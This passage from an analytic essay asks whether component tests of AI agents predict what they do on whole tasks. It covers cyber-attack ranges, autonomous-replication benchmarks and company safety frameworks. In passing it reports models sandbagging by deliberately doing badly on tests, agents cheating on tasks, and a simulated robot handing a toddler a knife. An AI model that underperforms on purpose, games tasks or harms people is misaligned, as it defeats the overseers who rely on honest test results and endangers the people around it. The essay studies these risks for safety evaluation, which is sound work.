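Tool use has stages too. In the SymPy job, the agent has to recognise that it should search the code instead of relying on what it remembers of the library. It then has to choose the search command, enter `kernS` as the search term, and pick the right file from the results. A single-turn BFCL question mostly tests the choice of tool and its arguments.

A correct tool call doesn't help if the agent ignores the result. In one of Wu and colleagues' airline tasks, a customer claimed to have Gold status. The agent looked up the account and found an ordinary membership, but still paid compensation based on the customer's claim. In the run with reminders, the second model prompted the agent to rely on the records.

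#### Recognising a need and acting on it

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied the first stage. Whether a tool is necessary depends on the model, since one model can multiply two numbers that another can't. They therefore ran each model ten times on every question without tools, and counted the tool as unnecessary for that model on that question if all ten answers were right. Then they gave the model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems, or a search tool for 817 factual questions, and recorded whether it used the tool.

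The four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, made the wrong choice about whether to use a tool on 27% to 54% of the arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 45% of the problems it could reliably solve alone, while Llama-3.2-3B called it on only 25% of the problems where it needed help and 31% of those where it didn't.

To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model needed the tool from its internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes a question. In the two models they traced in detail, most of the wrong choices came on questions where the classifier was right. The information was present in the internal states, but the model didn't act on it, which Cheng and colleagues call the gap between knowing and doing.

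The researchers then let the classifier decide whether the model called the tool. On new arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's share of wrong choices fell from 42% to 9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 38% to 15%. But Qwen needed the calculator on only 14% of the problems, so never calling it would have cut its share of wrong choices to 14% without a classifier. The classifier helped less on factual questions, where wrong choices fell from 30% to 20% for Qwen and from 29% to 16% for Llama.

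"Knowing" may be too strong a word. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so it shows that the model's internal state contains useful information, not that the model had concluded it needed help. Missed calculator calls are a more serious problem than unnecessary ones, which waste time but rarely ruin a task.

The problem also occurs in larger models. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) finds that GPT-5.5 misjudges when it needs tools, so it makes some unnecessary calls and omits some necessary ones.

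Asking a model whether it needs a tool would not measure how it normally handles this stage, because asking can change what the model does. When Cheng and colleagues asked models this before letting them answer, the question changed what they did in up to 49% of cases. Without being asked about tools, Llama-3.1-8B used the search tool on 27% of the factual questions. When asked, it said it needed no tool for any of them, and then used none.

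### Choosing one set of instructions from several

Many agents can load skills, which are folders containing a short description, detailed instructions for a particular job and sometimes scripts. The agent sees the description first and opens the rest only if it decides that the skill applies. A skill that works well when it is the only one available may therefore go unused when the agent has fifty to choose from.

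Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, present a method called ACES for measuring what a skill adds. It runs the same agent on the same task with and without the skill. The difference is the skill's lift:

lift = average score with the skill − average score without it.

Across 947 pairs of runs, the average score was 0.746 with the skill and 0.533 without it, a gain of 0.213. Two of the six measures in that score reward the agent for using the skill or following the expected steps, which an agent without the skill may be unable to do. On the two measures based only on results, the gain was 0.180. The skill lowered the overall score in 87 pairs.

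To separate the value of the instructions from the difficulty of finding them, Kevin and colleagues measure the lift both when the skill is alone and when it sits in a group of other skills:

routing premium = group lift − isolated lift.

A negative result means the skill helps less when the agent has to choose it from among others. Kevin and colleagues treat even a result near zero as a possible warning sign, which is odd, because zero means competition from other skills didn't make the skill less helpful.

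They don't report a measured pair of lifts to put into the formula, but one of their experiments gives a good idea of the size. It placed five skills in workspaces with 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 visible skills. The average lift stayed between 0.133 and 0.149 in all the workspaces with up to 20. The largest possible loss from competition in that range is therefore

0.133 − 0.149 = −0.016,

or about a tenth of the skill's value. With 50 skills, however, the agent passed 55% of the tasks, compared with 72.5% when the skill was alone. If its success without the skill stayed the same, the routing premium on the pass rate was −17.5 points. The average run also grew from about four minutes to more than 21.

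Testing a skill by itself therefore predicted its performance in crowded workspaces well up to a point, but poorly beyond it. For 62 skills, Kevin and colleagues also compared the lift with two quality scores based on the skill's text, one from fixed rules and one from a language model. Neither score predicted the lift, with rank correlations of −0.02 and −0.03.

How much skills improve an agent's score depends on the agent. When Kevin and colleagues ran skills in Codex with different models, GPT-5.5 did so well without the skills that they added less to its score. A developer who adds the improvement measured on an old model to a new model's score would count some of the same ability twice.

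### Can testers add the missing stages?

Most of these failures are better evidence that component tests are incomplete than that they can't predict performance on whole tasks. In MERIT, correct retrieval 92% of the time and correct use 55% of the time combine to give the observed success rate of about 50%, as expected for numbers that come from the same runs. But it would be easy to measure separately how often a model correctly uses what it retrieves. A tester could show a model an old and a new refund amount, ask it to pay the refund, and see which amount it pays. Tests with 50 visible skills, or with lookups that contradict a customer, would be just as easy to build.

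Testing whether an agent notices a need is harder, because asking about the need reveals it. The tester has to put the agent in the middle of a task without mentioning the need, as Guo and colleagues did when they had three models take over from the same saved points in banking conversations. Such tests could still be much shorter than a whole task, but they need an environment, a history and a scaffold, so they are not component tests in the usual sense.

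More memory tests also wouldn't explain why agents in MemoryArena failed even when they had the correct earlier results. Predicting those failures would take tests of reasoning over long chains of constraints, and shorter reasoning tests may not be enough. None of these studies has used scores for the separate stages to predict how a new agent would do on whole tasks, so the case for adding tests of the missing stages rests so far on explaining failures after they happen.

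## Do combined systems gain abilities that no component test foretold?

Component tests can also underestimate an agent, which then does something that no score had suggested. In 2026 general-purpose language models steered a simulated humanoid robot, designed proteins that bound to their targets in a laboratory, and wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Surprise at such results doesn't show that tests of the parts couldn't have predicted them, since people can be surprised without any forecast having failed. If nobody could have predicted them from those tests, that would be a strong argument for testing only the assembled system.

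### What counts as unforetold

An ability is unforetold if someone wrote down a forecast before the test, based on stated evidence, and the forecast gave a low chance to a result as good as the actual one. Suppose a forecaster looks at an agent's scores on programming exercises and tool calls, and gives it a 5% chance of fixing half the bugs on a list. The agent fixes 60%. The ability was unforetold relative to that forecast. Another forecaster, who had also measured how often the agent repairs its own mistakes, might have put the chance at 70%, and relative to that forecast nothing odd happened. (One miss also proves little, since things with a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty.)

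An ability is new if no earlier system had it, and sudden if a score rose sharply after a small change in the system. A new or sudden ability can still be predicted, just as astronomers can predict a solar eclipse to the second. A failed forecast doesn't show that an ability was impossible to predict, because the forecaster may have looked at the wrong evidence. If nobody wrote down a forecast, we can't establish whether the ability was predicted, even if people remember being surprised.

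### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) started the modern argument with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero, and scores jumped at 13 billion.

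Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from the grading. An arithmetic answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so steady improvement on single digits barely raises the score until the model gets nearly all of them right. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's improvement looked smooth. Using more test questions, they also found that the small models scored above zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

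Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predict ordinary text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction passed a certain level. This threshold remained under smoother scoring measures, so the grading method can't explain every case.

A real bend in the performance curve may still be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave weaker models extra training on the task itself, which made the improvement appear earlier. They could then sometimes predict where it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing. Ruan and colleagues also fitted their S-shaped curve to several tasks from the original dispute and forecast the rise from weaker models' results. These researchers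 already knew the results they were predicting, which makes prediction easier.

### A sharp rise from a smooth one

All of this concerned single models, but the arithmetic matters even more for agents, which have many more chances to go wrong. Take a 20-step task in which every step has to succeed and the success rates multiply:

| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Gain if each step improves by one more point |
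|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.3 points |
| 85% | 4% | 1.0 points |
| 90% | 12% | 3.0 points |
| 95% | 36% | 8.4 points |

The same small improvement in each step is worth about 26 times as much at the bottom of the table as at the top.

Suppose the rows are four models released a year apart, and three forecasters have seen only the first three models. The first forecaster expects the whole-task score to rise by 8 points, as it did with the last release, and predicts 20%. The second expects the score to roughly triple again and predicts 38%. The third has measured the single steps, expects the score on those to rise another five points, and predicts 36% for the whole task. Only the first forecaster will describe the fourth model as a sudden leap.

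A small test makes the jump look even bigger. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time has a 56% chance of solving none of these tasks in 50 tries, so the tester will probably report that it lacks the ability.

The leap is still real for a company that needs finished tasks. Partly finished tasks are of little use to it, so it gets almost nothing from the first model and a good deal from the fourth. The smoother measure helps forecasters predict the leap, but only if success rates on single steps multiply roughly as they assume, and the chains of office jobs showed that they often don't.

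### Four checks

Before anyone counts a surprising result as evidence against component tests, it should go through four questions:

- Did someone write down a forecast beforehand, and what evidence did it use?
- Does the jump remain under a different measure, such as partial credit?
- Does it remain after somebody corrects the grading? (Regrading alone moved the CORE-Bench score of Opus 4.5 from 78% to 95%.)
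- Did a new part, such as a checker, a search procedure or a tool, supply the ability?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the component scores may have described the model well, and the new ability may have surprised the forecaster because they had pictured the model in a different system.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the clearest case of a new part. A person supplies a program and an automatic evaluator. Gemini models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores each new version, and a database keeps good versions as examples for later prompts. The loop can run for thousands of rounds.

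Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. That record stood for 56 years before the system improved it by one multiplication. DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known answer about three quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time. Taken together, these results look much less like a sudden new ability than the 4×4 record does alone.

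Anyone can check by algebra that the 48 multiplications give the right product, so the grading isn't in doubt. In their white paper, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) also removed parts of the system one at a time on two of the problems. The results got worse each time, including when they removed the evolutionary search or used only a small model.

A test that asks a model for one answer per maths problem measures how often its first attempt is right. AlphaEvolve instead needs the model to produce an occasional small improvement that the evaluator can detect, and it can discard the rest. A forecaster would have learned more from FunSearch, a system DeepMind described in December 2023, which paired an older language model with an evaluator and had already found new results in mathematics. From that, the forecaster could reasonably have expected a better model in a similar loop to find more,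 though probably not this particular result.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof that a computer can check, written in the language Lean. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from the researcher Tianyi Peng.

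Of the four cases, this one is the strongest candidate for an ability that no component test foretold. People had expected the job to take years. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard held a five-year grant to do it. The result also went further than Peng had expected. But a grant for human mathematicians is at best a forecast of how fast people work, and Anthropic's account doesn't give Peng's expectation as a date or a probability. So nobody can say how far off a forecast based on Claude's component scores would have been.

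The success looks less abrupt when measured by the number of theorems proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* charts a running total for each day of the run. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems in all and used 29,500 of them. Someone watching the total could have seen the work advancing, but not how hard the remaining theorems were.

Correcting the grading is unlikely to change the result, because Lean checked every step of the proof and a separate program confirmed that the proved statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematics library.

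Lean also helps to explain how such a long proof was possible. If each of the 29,500 theorems had a 99.99% chance of being right and nothing checked them, the chance that all of them were right would be only 5%:

0.9999^29,500 ≈ 0.05.

Now suppose an agent proves a given statement only half the time, but Lean rejects every bad proof and the agents can try up to 20 times. The chance of getting through the whole list is

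(1 − 0.5^20)^29,500 ≈ 0.97.

The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that every statement is true and that attempts fail independently. But they show how a checker can help a model with a mediocre success rate finish a proof. A forecaster who only multiplied Claude's success rate on single theorems would have put the chance of finishing the proof at almost zero.

However, Lean was years old, and the first attempts failed even with it. The agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. This fits Anthropic's earlier finding, from tests of agent swarms, that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another. The effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform for this kind of work. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind it, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An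 agent could ask which unproved statements were ready to work on, so it didn't have to remember the state of the whole project. The failed and successful attempts had much the same goal and used the same proof checker, but the successful one had a better way to share work.

A later run makes the platform look less essential. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering them. They used a shared database, a common code repository and one lead agent that handed out work. But they also used an early version of a newer model, and they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas (smaller results) from the first run. Because so much changed at once, the rerun can't show whether the better model, the database or the head start replaced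 the platform. When the agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, a problem that no test of a model could reveal.

### Protein design

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task usually done with specialised biology models. In the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins for five targets, and at least one design bound to each target.

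Only 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) succeeded, so success on five out of five targets makes the skill look more reliable than it was. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news summary, shows that the 35 were spread very unevenly across targets, with 18 binding to one target and only one binding to the target called TrkA.

The count of targets is easy to push up. With about 64 designs per target, the average here, a designer whose proteins bind 1% of the time would hit a given target at least once with a probability of

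1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 0.47.

At a 5% success rate, the same formula gives 0.96, so a model that improved from 1% to 5% would go from hitting about half of its targets to nearly all of them. The 20-step task showed the same sharp rise, but here one success is enough.

According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. The 10.9% is therefore the result of the combined models. It is also below the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, though the two figures come from separate experiments. The general models did better at redesigning the binding loops of small antibodies, where 128 of 182 new sequences bound.

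Laboratory binding tests don't depend on an answer key, so their results are more reliable than most benchmark scores. But binding is only an early step towards a useful protein, which must also be stable, specific and safe. Some of OpenAI's computer benchmarks may be easier than they look, since the models could have memorised parts of them.

Earlier results had pointed in this direction. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found, before the model's June release, that it excelled at carrying out protein-design workflows. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 at ranking mutations by their effect on stability, and GPT-6.2 scored 0.57, a clear improvement, though the older model already knew a fair amount about proteins. Predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence remained a weakness, so a forecaster who relied on that component test would have been too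 pessimistic about design.

### A humanoid robot

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice episodes per task and was then tested on ten new scenes, carrying over only the notes and code it had written. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

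With partial credit, Astra scored 71.0 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, a gap of 13.5 points. Counting only full successes, the gap was 18 points. Astra led on both measures, so the choice of measure exaggerates the difference but doesn't create it. Averaging across tasks hides more than the choice of measure does, because controlling a humanoid takes several abilities and the models have gained only some of them. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, and Astra was perfect on the toy piano, the abacus and an assembly task on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

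*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) calls the success of general models at robotics perhaps the most surprising recent development in the field. But it also collects decades of published predictions about household robots, most of which were too optimistic about how soon robots would arrive. In 2005, for example, a South Korean minister expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020.

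More specific hints came shortly before. In July 2026 Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave language models control of several robots, including a simulated humanoid. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, its skill at 3D modelling made people wonder whether it could control robots too. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes the following week, and by the fifth attempt it had produced a very good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. This is close to what defenders of component tests hope for, because somebody noticed a jump in one skill and correctly guessed what it would make possible. But the guess was a hunch, and nobody could have predicted from the model's 3D modelling that the piano would be easy and the laundry hopeless.

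The program around the model also matters a great deal. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two tests when it steered the arms directly from what it saw, but only 25% of the time on the easier test when it had to choose from ready-made movements described in text. A tester who tried only the ready-made movements would have concluded that the model was bad at robotics.

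Removing part of a system can show what that part contributes. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports an experiment of this kind on the simulator RoboColiseum. The complete system fitted a block into a box in all four layouts. Without a record of its earlier actions, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. Four layouts provide little more than anecdotal evidence, but a test of spatial reasoning is unlikely to measure whether a system remembers its own failures.

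Combined systems can also fail in ways that component tests did not predict. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models through everyday situations, first as text and then with a simulated robot. In text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Such failures often happened because a model had misunderstood its surroundings. The researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, the study compares a text test with a combined system unusually directly, and the text results did not predict the failures with the robot.

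### Missing measurements or too many combinations?

These cases may have been surprising because measurements were missing. Earlier tests could have measured single-step success rates, hits per design and performance with a checker attached, each of which would have made the results look more gradual. AlphaEvolve fits this explanation well because FunSearch had already shown what an evaluator can add. The protein result also fits well because the earlier model was already good at neighbouring tasks.

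The rival reading is that nobody could have known which measurements to collect, because there are too many possible systems. Ten models, ten scaffolds and 20 tools that can each be present or absent make

10 × 10 × 2^20 ≈ 105 million systems.

At roughly $600 for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, testing them all would cost about $63 billion, and that covers one kind of task.

The usual answer is that not every combination of tools needs testing. If tools affect each other only in pairs, 20 tools need 20 single tests and 190 tests of pairs for each model and scaffold, instead of tests of about a million combinations. This works when findings from one combination apply to the next, but they don't always. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with separate agents for each user in four simulated settings. The separate agents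 did worse in all four, so the general direction was predictable. How they failed varied a lot with the model and the setting, and so did the changes that helped. Agents that shared a budget did better with a designated leader and clear priorities. Agents placing group orders did better when they were prevented from ordering before they had read their messages.

The list of parts also isn't fixed, which is a harder problem for forecasters. Counting combinations assumes that all the tools already exist, and a forecaster who had never heard of Prove2Me couldn't have included it. I don't think any amount of component testing can fully solve this, and "missing measurements" is a strained description of a tool that nobody has built.

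Forecasters can still make conditional predictions. Before Prove2Me, a tester could have tracked the project by hand for a few agents, told each one what to prove next, and watched whether they stopped interfering with each other. If the interference had stopped, the tester could reasonably have forecast that agents could probably formalize very long proofs once someone found a good way to coordinate them. The forecast would not have included when that would happen, and in this case the timing was what surprised people.

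## Can weak component scores rule out a dangerous ability?

Safety testers often want to forecast a failure. Before a company releases a model, they try to show that nobody could use it to build a system that, say, breaks into a corporate network by itself. A test of the whole dangerous task may be too expensive or too risky, so they look for a skill the task needs and test that. The argument goes like this:

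1. The harmful task requires a certain skill.
2. The model lacks that skill.
3. So no system built on the model can do the task.

As a harmless example, suppose a model never manages to write the corrected lines of `kernS`, and a tester concludes that no agent using that model can stop the user's program from crashing. The tester could be wrong, because the agent might install a newer version of SymPy in which somebody has already fixed the bug, so the task didn't require the skill. Or the agent might hand the function to a second model that is better at programming. In that case the task did require the skill, but the system had it even though the first model didn't. The proof that two agents can reach a forbidden goal together when neither could alone relies on this second possibility.

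The test may also have missed a skill the model has. If a model fails 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. At 6%, someone who can try 100 times and recognise a success will almost certainly get one. The testers may have used a poor prompt or too small a budget, and the model may have refused the request or deliberately done badly. Even if they did everything right, they could only use the scaffolds that existed at the time.

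### One low score or twenty high ones

Suppose a task needs 20 skills, and a system succeeds at one of them only 2% of the time. It can't complete the task in more than 2% of attempts, however good it is at the other 19.

Suppose a task requires 20 skills, and a system succeeds at each of them 95% of the time. It could complete the task 95% of the time, never, or anything in between, depending on how often the failures coincide. So although we can sometimes rule out an ability from a single low score, we can infer almost nothing about how often the system will complete the task from 20 high ones.

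The 2% limit no longer holds if something can replace the weak skill. A tool that supplies the skill 90% of the time raises the limit to at least 90%. The limit also holds only if the component test is no harder than using the skill in the real system. The test usually isn't harder, but the phone agent did better in live apps than on recorded screens because it could correct its mistakes only in the live apps.

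Whether a task can be done without a particular skill depends on the task, so someone has to think through the other ways of doing it. Testing the model cannot show that the skill is irreplaceable.

### Replication and its parts

RepliBench, which the UK government's AI Security Institute announced in April 2025, takes this approach to autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running without human help. It divides replication into component skills, a sensible design for a warning system because a full real-world test would be the event the testers want to prevent.

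Low scores on a skill that replication requires would be good evidence that a system can't replicate. High scores on every skill would be a reason to investigate further, because the system would still have to use the skills in the right order and recover from failures. The list of skills also reflects how people expect replication to happen. A system with a human accomplice, for example, might not need all of them.

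To find out whether scores on the parts anticipate success on the whole, testers need results for both. The Institute has them for cyberattacks.

### The cyber ranges

The Institute's narrow cyber tests each ask a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks on which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The Institute records how many steps the agent completes, so a range can show progress long before any model finishes it. The figures here come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* and, for runs with 100 million tokens, from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*:

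| Model on "The Last Ones" | Token budget | Average steps completed | Finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 of 32 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 of 32 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 of 32 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |

The steps are not equally hard. Before Mythos Preview, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but the Institute estimated that a human expert would need only about 6 hours for those steps, out of 14 for the whole attack. It later raised the total to 20 hours. Averages can also hide large differences between runs. Three of Mythos Preview's runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged only about 18.

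The narrow tests pointed in the right direction. No model could solve the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time in the same evaluation in which it became the first model to finish "The Last Ones". But multiplying success rates from the narrow tests would not have predicted that it could finish. At 73% per step, an agent would complete 32 steps in a row less than once in 20,000 attempts, so a tester who relied on that figure would have declared the attack practically impossible. Many of the steps are probably easier than an expert-level challenge, and an agent in a range can retry a failed step.

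Later results show the other half of the asymmetry, that models can do well on narrow tasks and still often fail to finish a full cyber range. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest narrow tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. Yet a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range "The Last Ones" in only 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The narrow tasks had become too easy to show how far either model was from finishing the range reliably, or to separate the two models, although with ten runs each, their difference on the range may be chance.

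The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't finish the "Cooling Tower" range because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The range had therefore hardly tested its skill at attacking industrial equipment, though the failure could easily have been misread as a lack of that skill. The newer version finished in 3 of 10 runs, so a safety argument based on the first result would have become outdated even without the release of a new model.

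These results don't show what the models could do against a well-defended company, because the ranges have no active defenders and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms.

### How developers use low scores

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a nearly standard form of the ruling-out argument. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines "critical capability levels" as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. If a model reaches none of these levels, the company considers it acceptable to release, because it should lack the necessary capabilities. But a model below these levels could still be dangerous if the company has overlooked a way to cause the same harm with weaker capabilities.

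Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach, OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model in place of more thorough evaluation. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. A model that crosses a threshold may then get a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. If a model crosses none, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action.

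Cheap tests are useful for deciding what to examine more closely. A false alarm takes up some experts' time, while a miss could lead to the release of a dangerous model, so the thresholds should be low enough to produce a fair number of false alarms. Ending the inquiry after a reassuring result, as OpenAI's rules allow, is riskier because cheap tests can miss an ability that appears only when a model has tools and chances to correct its mistakes.

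All three companies have written rules about elicitation. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse requests, using the best scaffolds available at the time. Google DeepMind tries to test the kinds of systems people are likely to build with the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its safeguards, and to consider what they could gain from scaffolds, further training and expert prompting.

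That version of Anthropic's policy also used easier tasks to rule out a harder one. Anthropic considered a model unable to automate AI research if tests showed it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Testing an easier prerequisite gives earlier warning, but once models pass, the test can no longer rule out the harder ability, even if they are still far from having it.

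### What happened to the sixfold margin

Better scaffolds and further training can make a model more capable after it is tested, so a safety argument needs some allowance for them. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and a dangerous threshold. The company dropped the number a year later because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the buffer.

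The 2025 version called instead for informal forecasts of how much elicitation and further training would improve the results before the next round of tests. It required a new assessment after six months of improvements in prompting, scaffolds and similar methods. Anthropic used elapsed time because it had no way to measure the improvements directly.

Anthropic's current policy mostly requires a convincing argument rather than a particular test result. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Google DeepMind similarly looks at how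 much AI has sped up its own research. Evidence of acceleration avoids the problem of combining component scores, but a company can observe it only after the acceleration has started.

Google DeepMind still has a margin, which it calls a safety buffer. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model could reach a critical level between full assessments. The framework gives no formula for the size of the buffer. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges it to be far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too sensitive, but it also means the margin depends on the same company judgment whose errors it is supposed to guard against.

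### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), "model" can include versions with different tools. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code says companies must test with elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches both the abilities of likely attackers and the way they expect people to use the model. This can include adapting the scaffold, the tools and the computing budget.

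A company would therefore struggle to meet the code if it tested only single answers from a model that people will mostly use as an agent. But "state of the art" refers to methods that exist when the company runs its tests, so a company can follow the rule fully and still get a much lower result than someone using a scaffold built a year later.

### METR's inference about future models

METR tried to make that kind of allowance explicit in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It asked whether six more months of development could produce a system that speeds up AI research tenfold, or one that can acquire and defend the resources it needs to run outside human control. METR tested whole software tasks instead of separate skills, but the reasoning has the same form. Both dangers require long, reliable independent work, so if the evidence shows that models won't be able to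 do it, both are unlikely.

METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. It then resampled its data on earlier OpenAI models to get a range of plausible growth rates, and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. At the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the horizon reached 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR expected most other reasonable calculations to stay below 20 hours, so it used that as its upper limit.

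METR still had to show that a 20-hour horizon would be too short to be dangerous. For AI research, it argued that checking and correcting AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. The work can't go ten times faster if people have to do that checking, so a tenfold speed-up would need almost complete automation with very little oversight. METR expected agents to remain too unreliable for that. It expected an agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours to have an 80% horizon of only about five hours.

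METR also checked whether it had underestimated the model. OpenAI's Codex scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's, with a horizon below one hour, and allowing more than 5 million tokens per attempt helped only a little. When METR counted successful cheating as success and removed seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose to about 5 hours and 15 minutes. Even from there, the horizon would have to double about every three months to reach 20 hours in six months, which is faster than the four-month and seven-month trends METR was using. From the main estimate, it would have to double about every two months.

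METR was unusually open about the assumptions in its calculation, but some of them are hard to check. It relied on statements from OpenAI that it couldn't verify, and it excluded major breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing. METR could also forecast a horizon of 20 hours but would have had trouble recognising one, because its tasks were too short. A hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on every task would have had a measured horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15.6 without the faulty tasks.

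METR treats its test results as a rough upper limit on real-world ability, because agents that solve hour-long programming tasks have also made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, because methods for eliciting models' abilities keep improving. Both effects are real, but neither organisation has shown which is larger for a particular dangerous task.

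### Can measured gains set the margin?

Any allowance for future scaffolds can fairly be called a guess, and Anthropic's experience with its sixfold buffer supports that criticism. A natural response is to measure how much advances in elicitation have improved results so far and use that as the margin.

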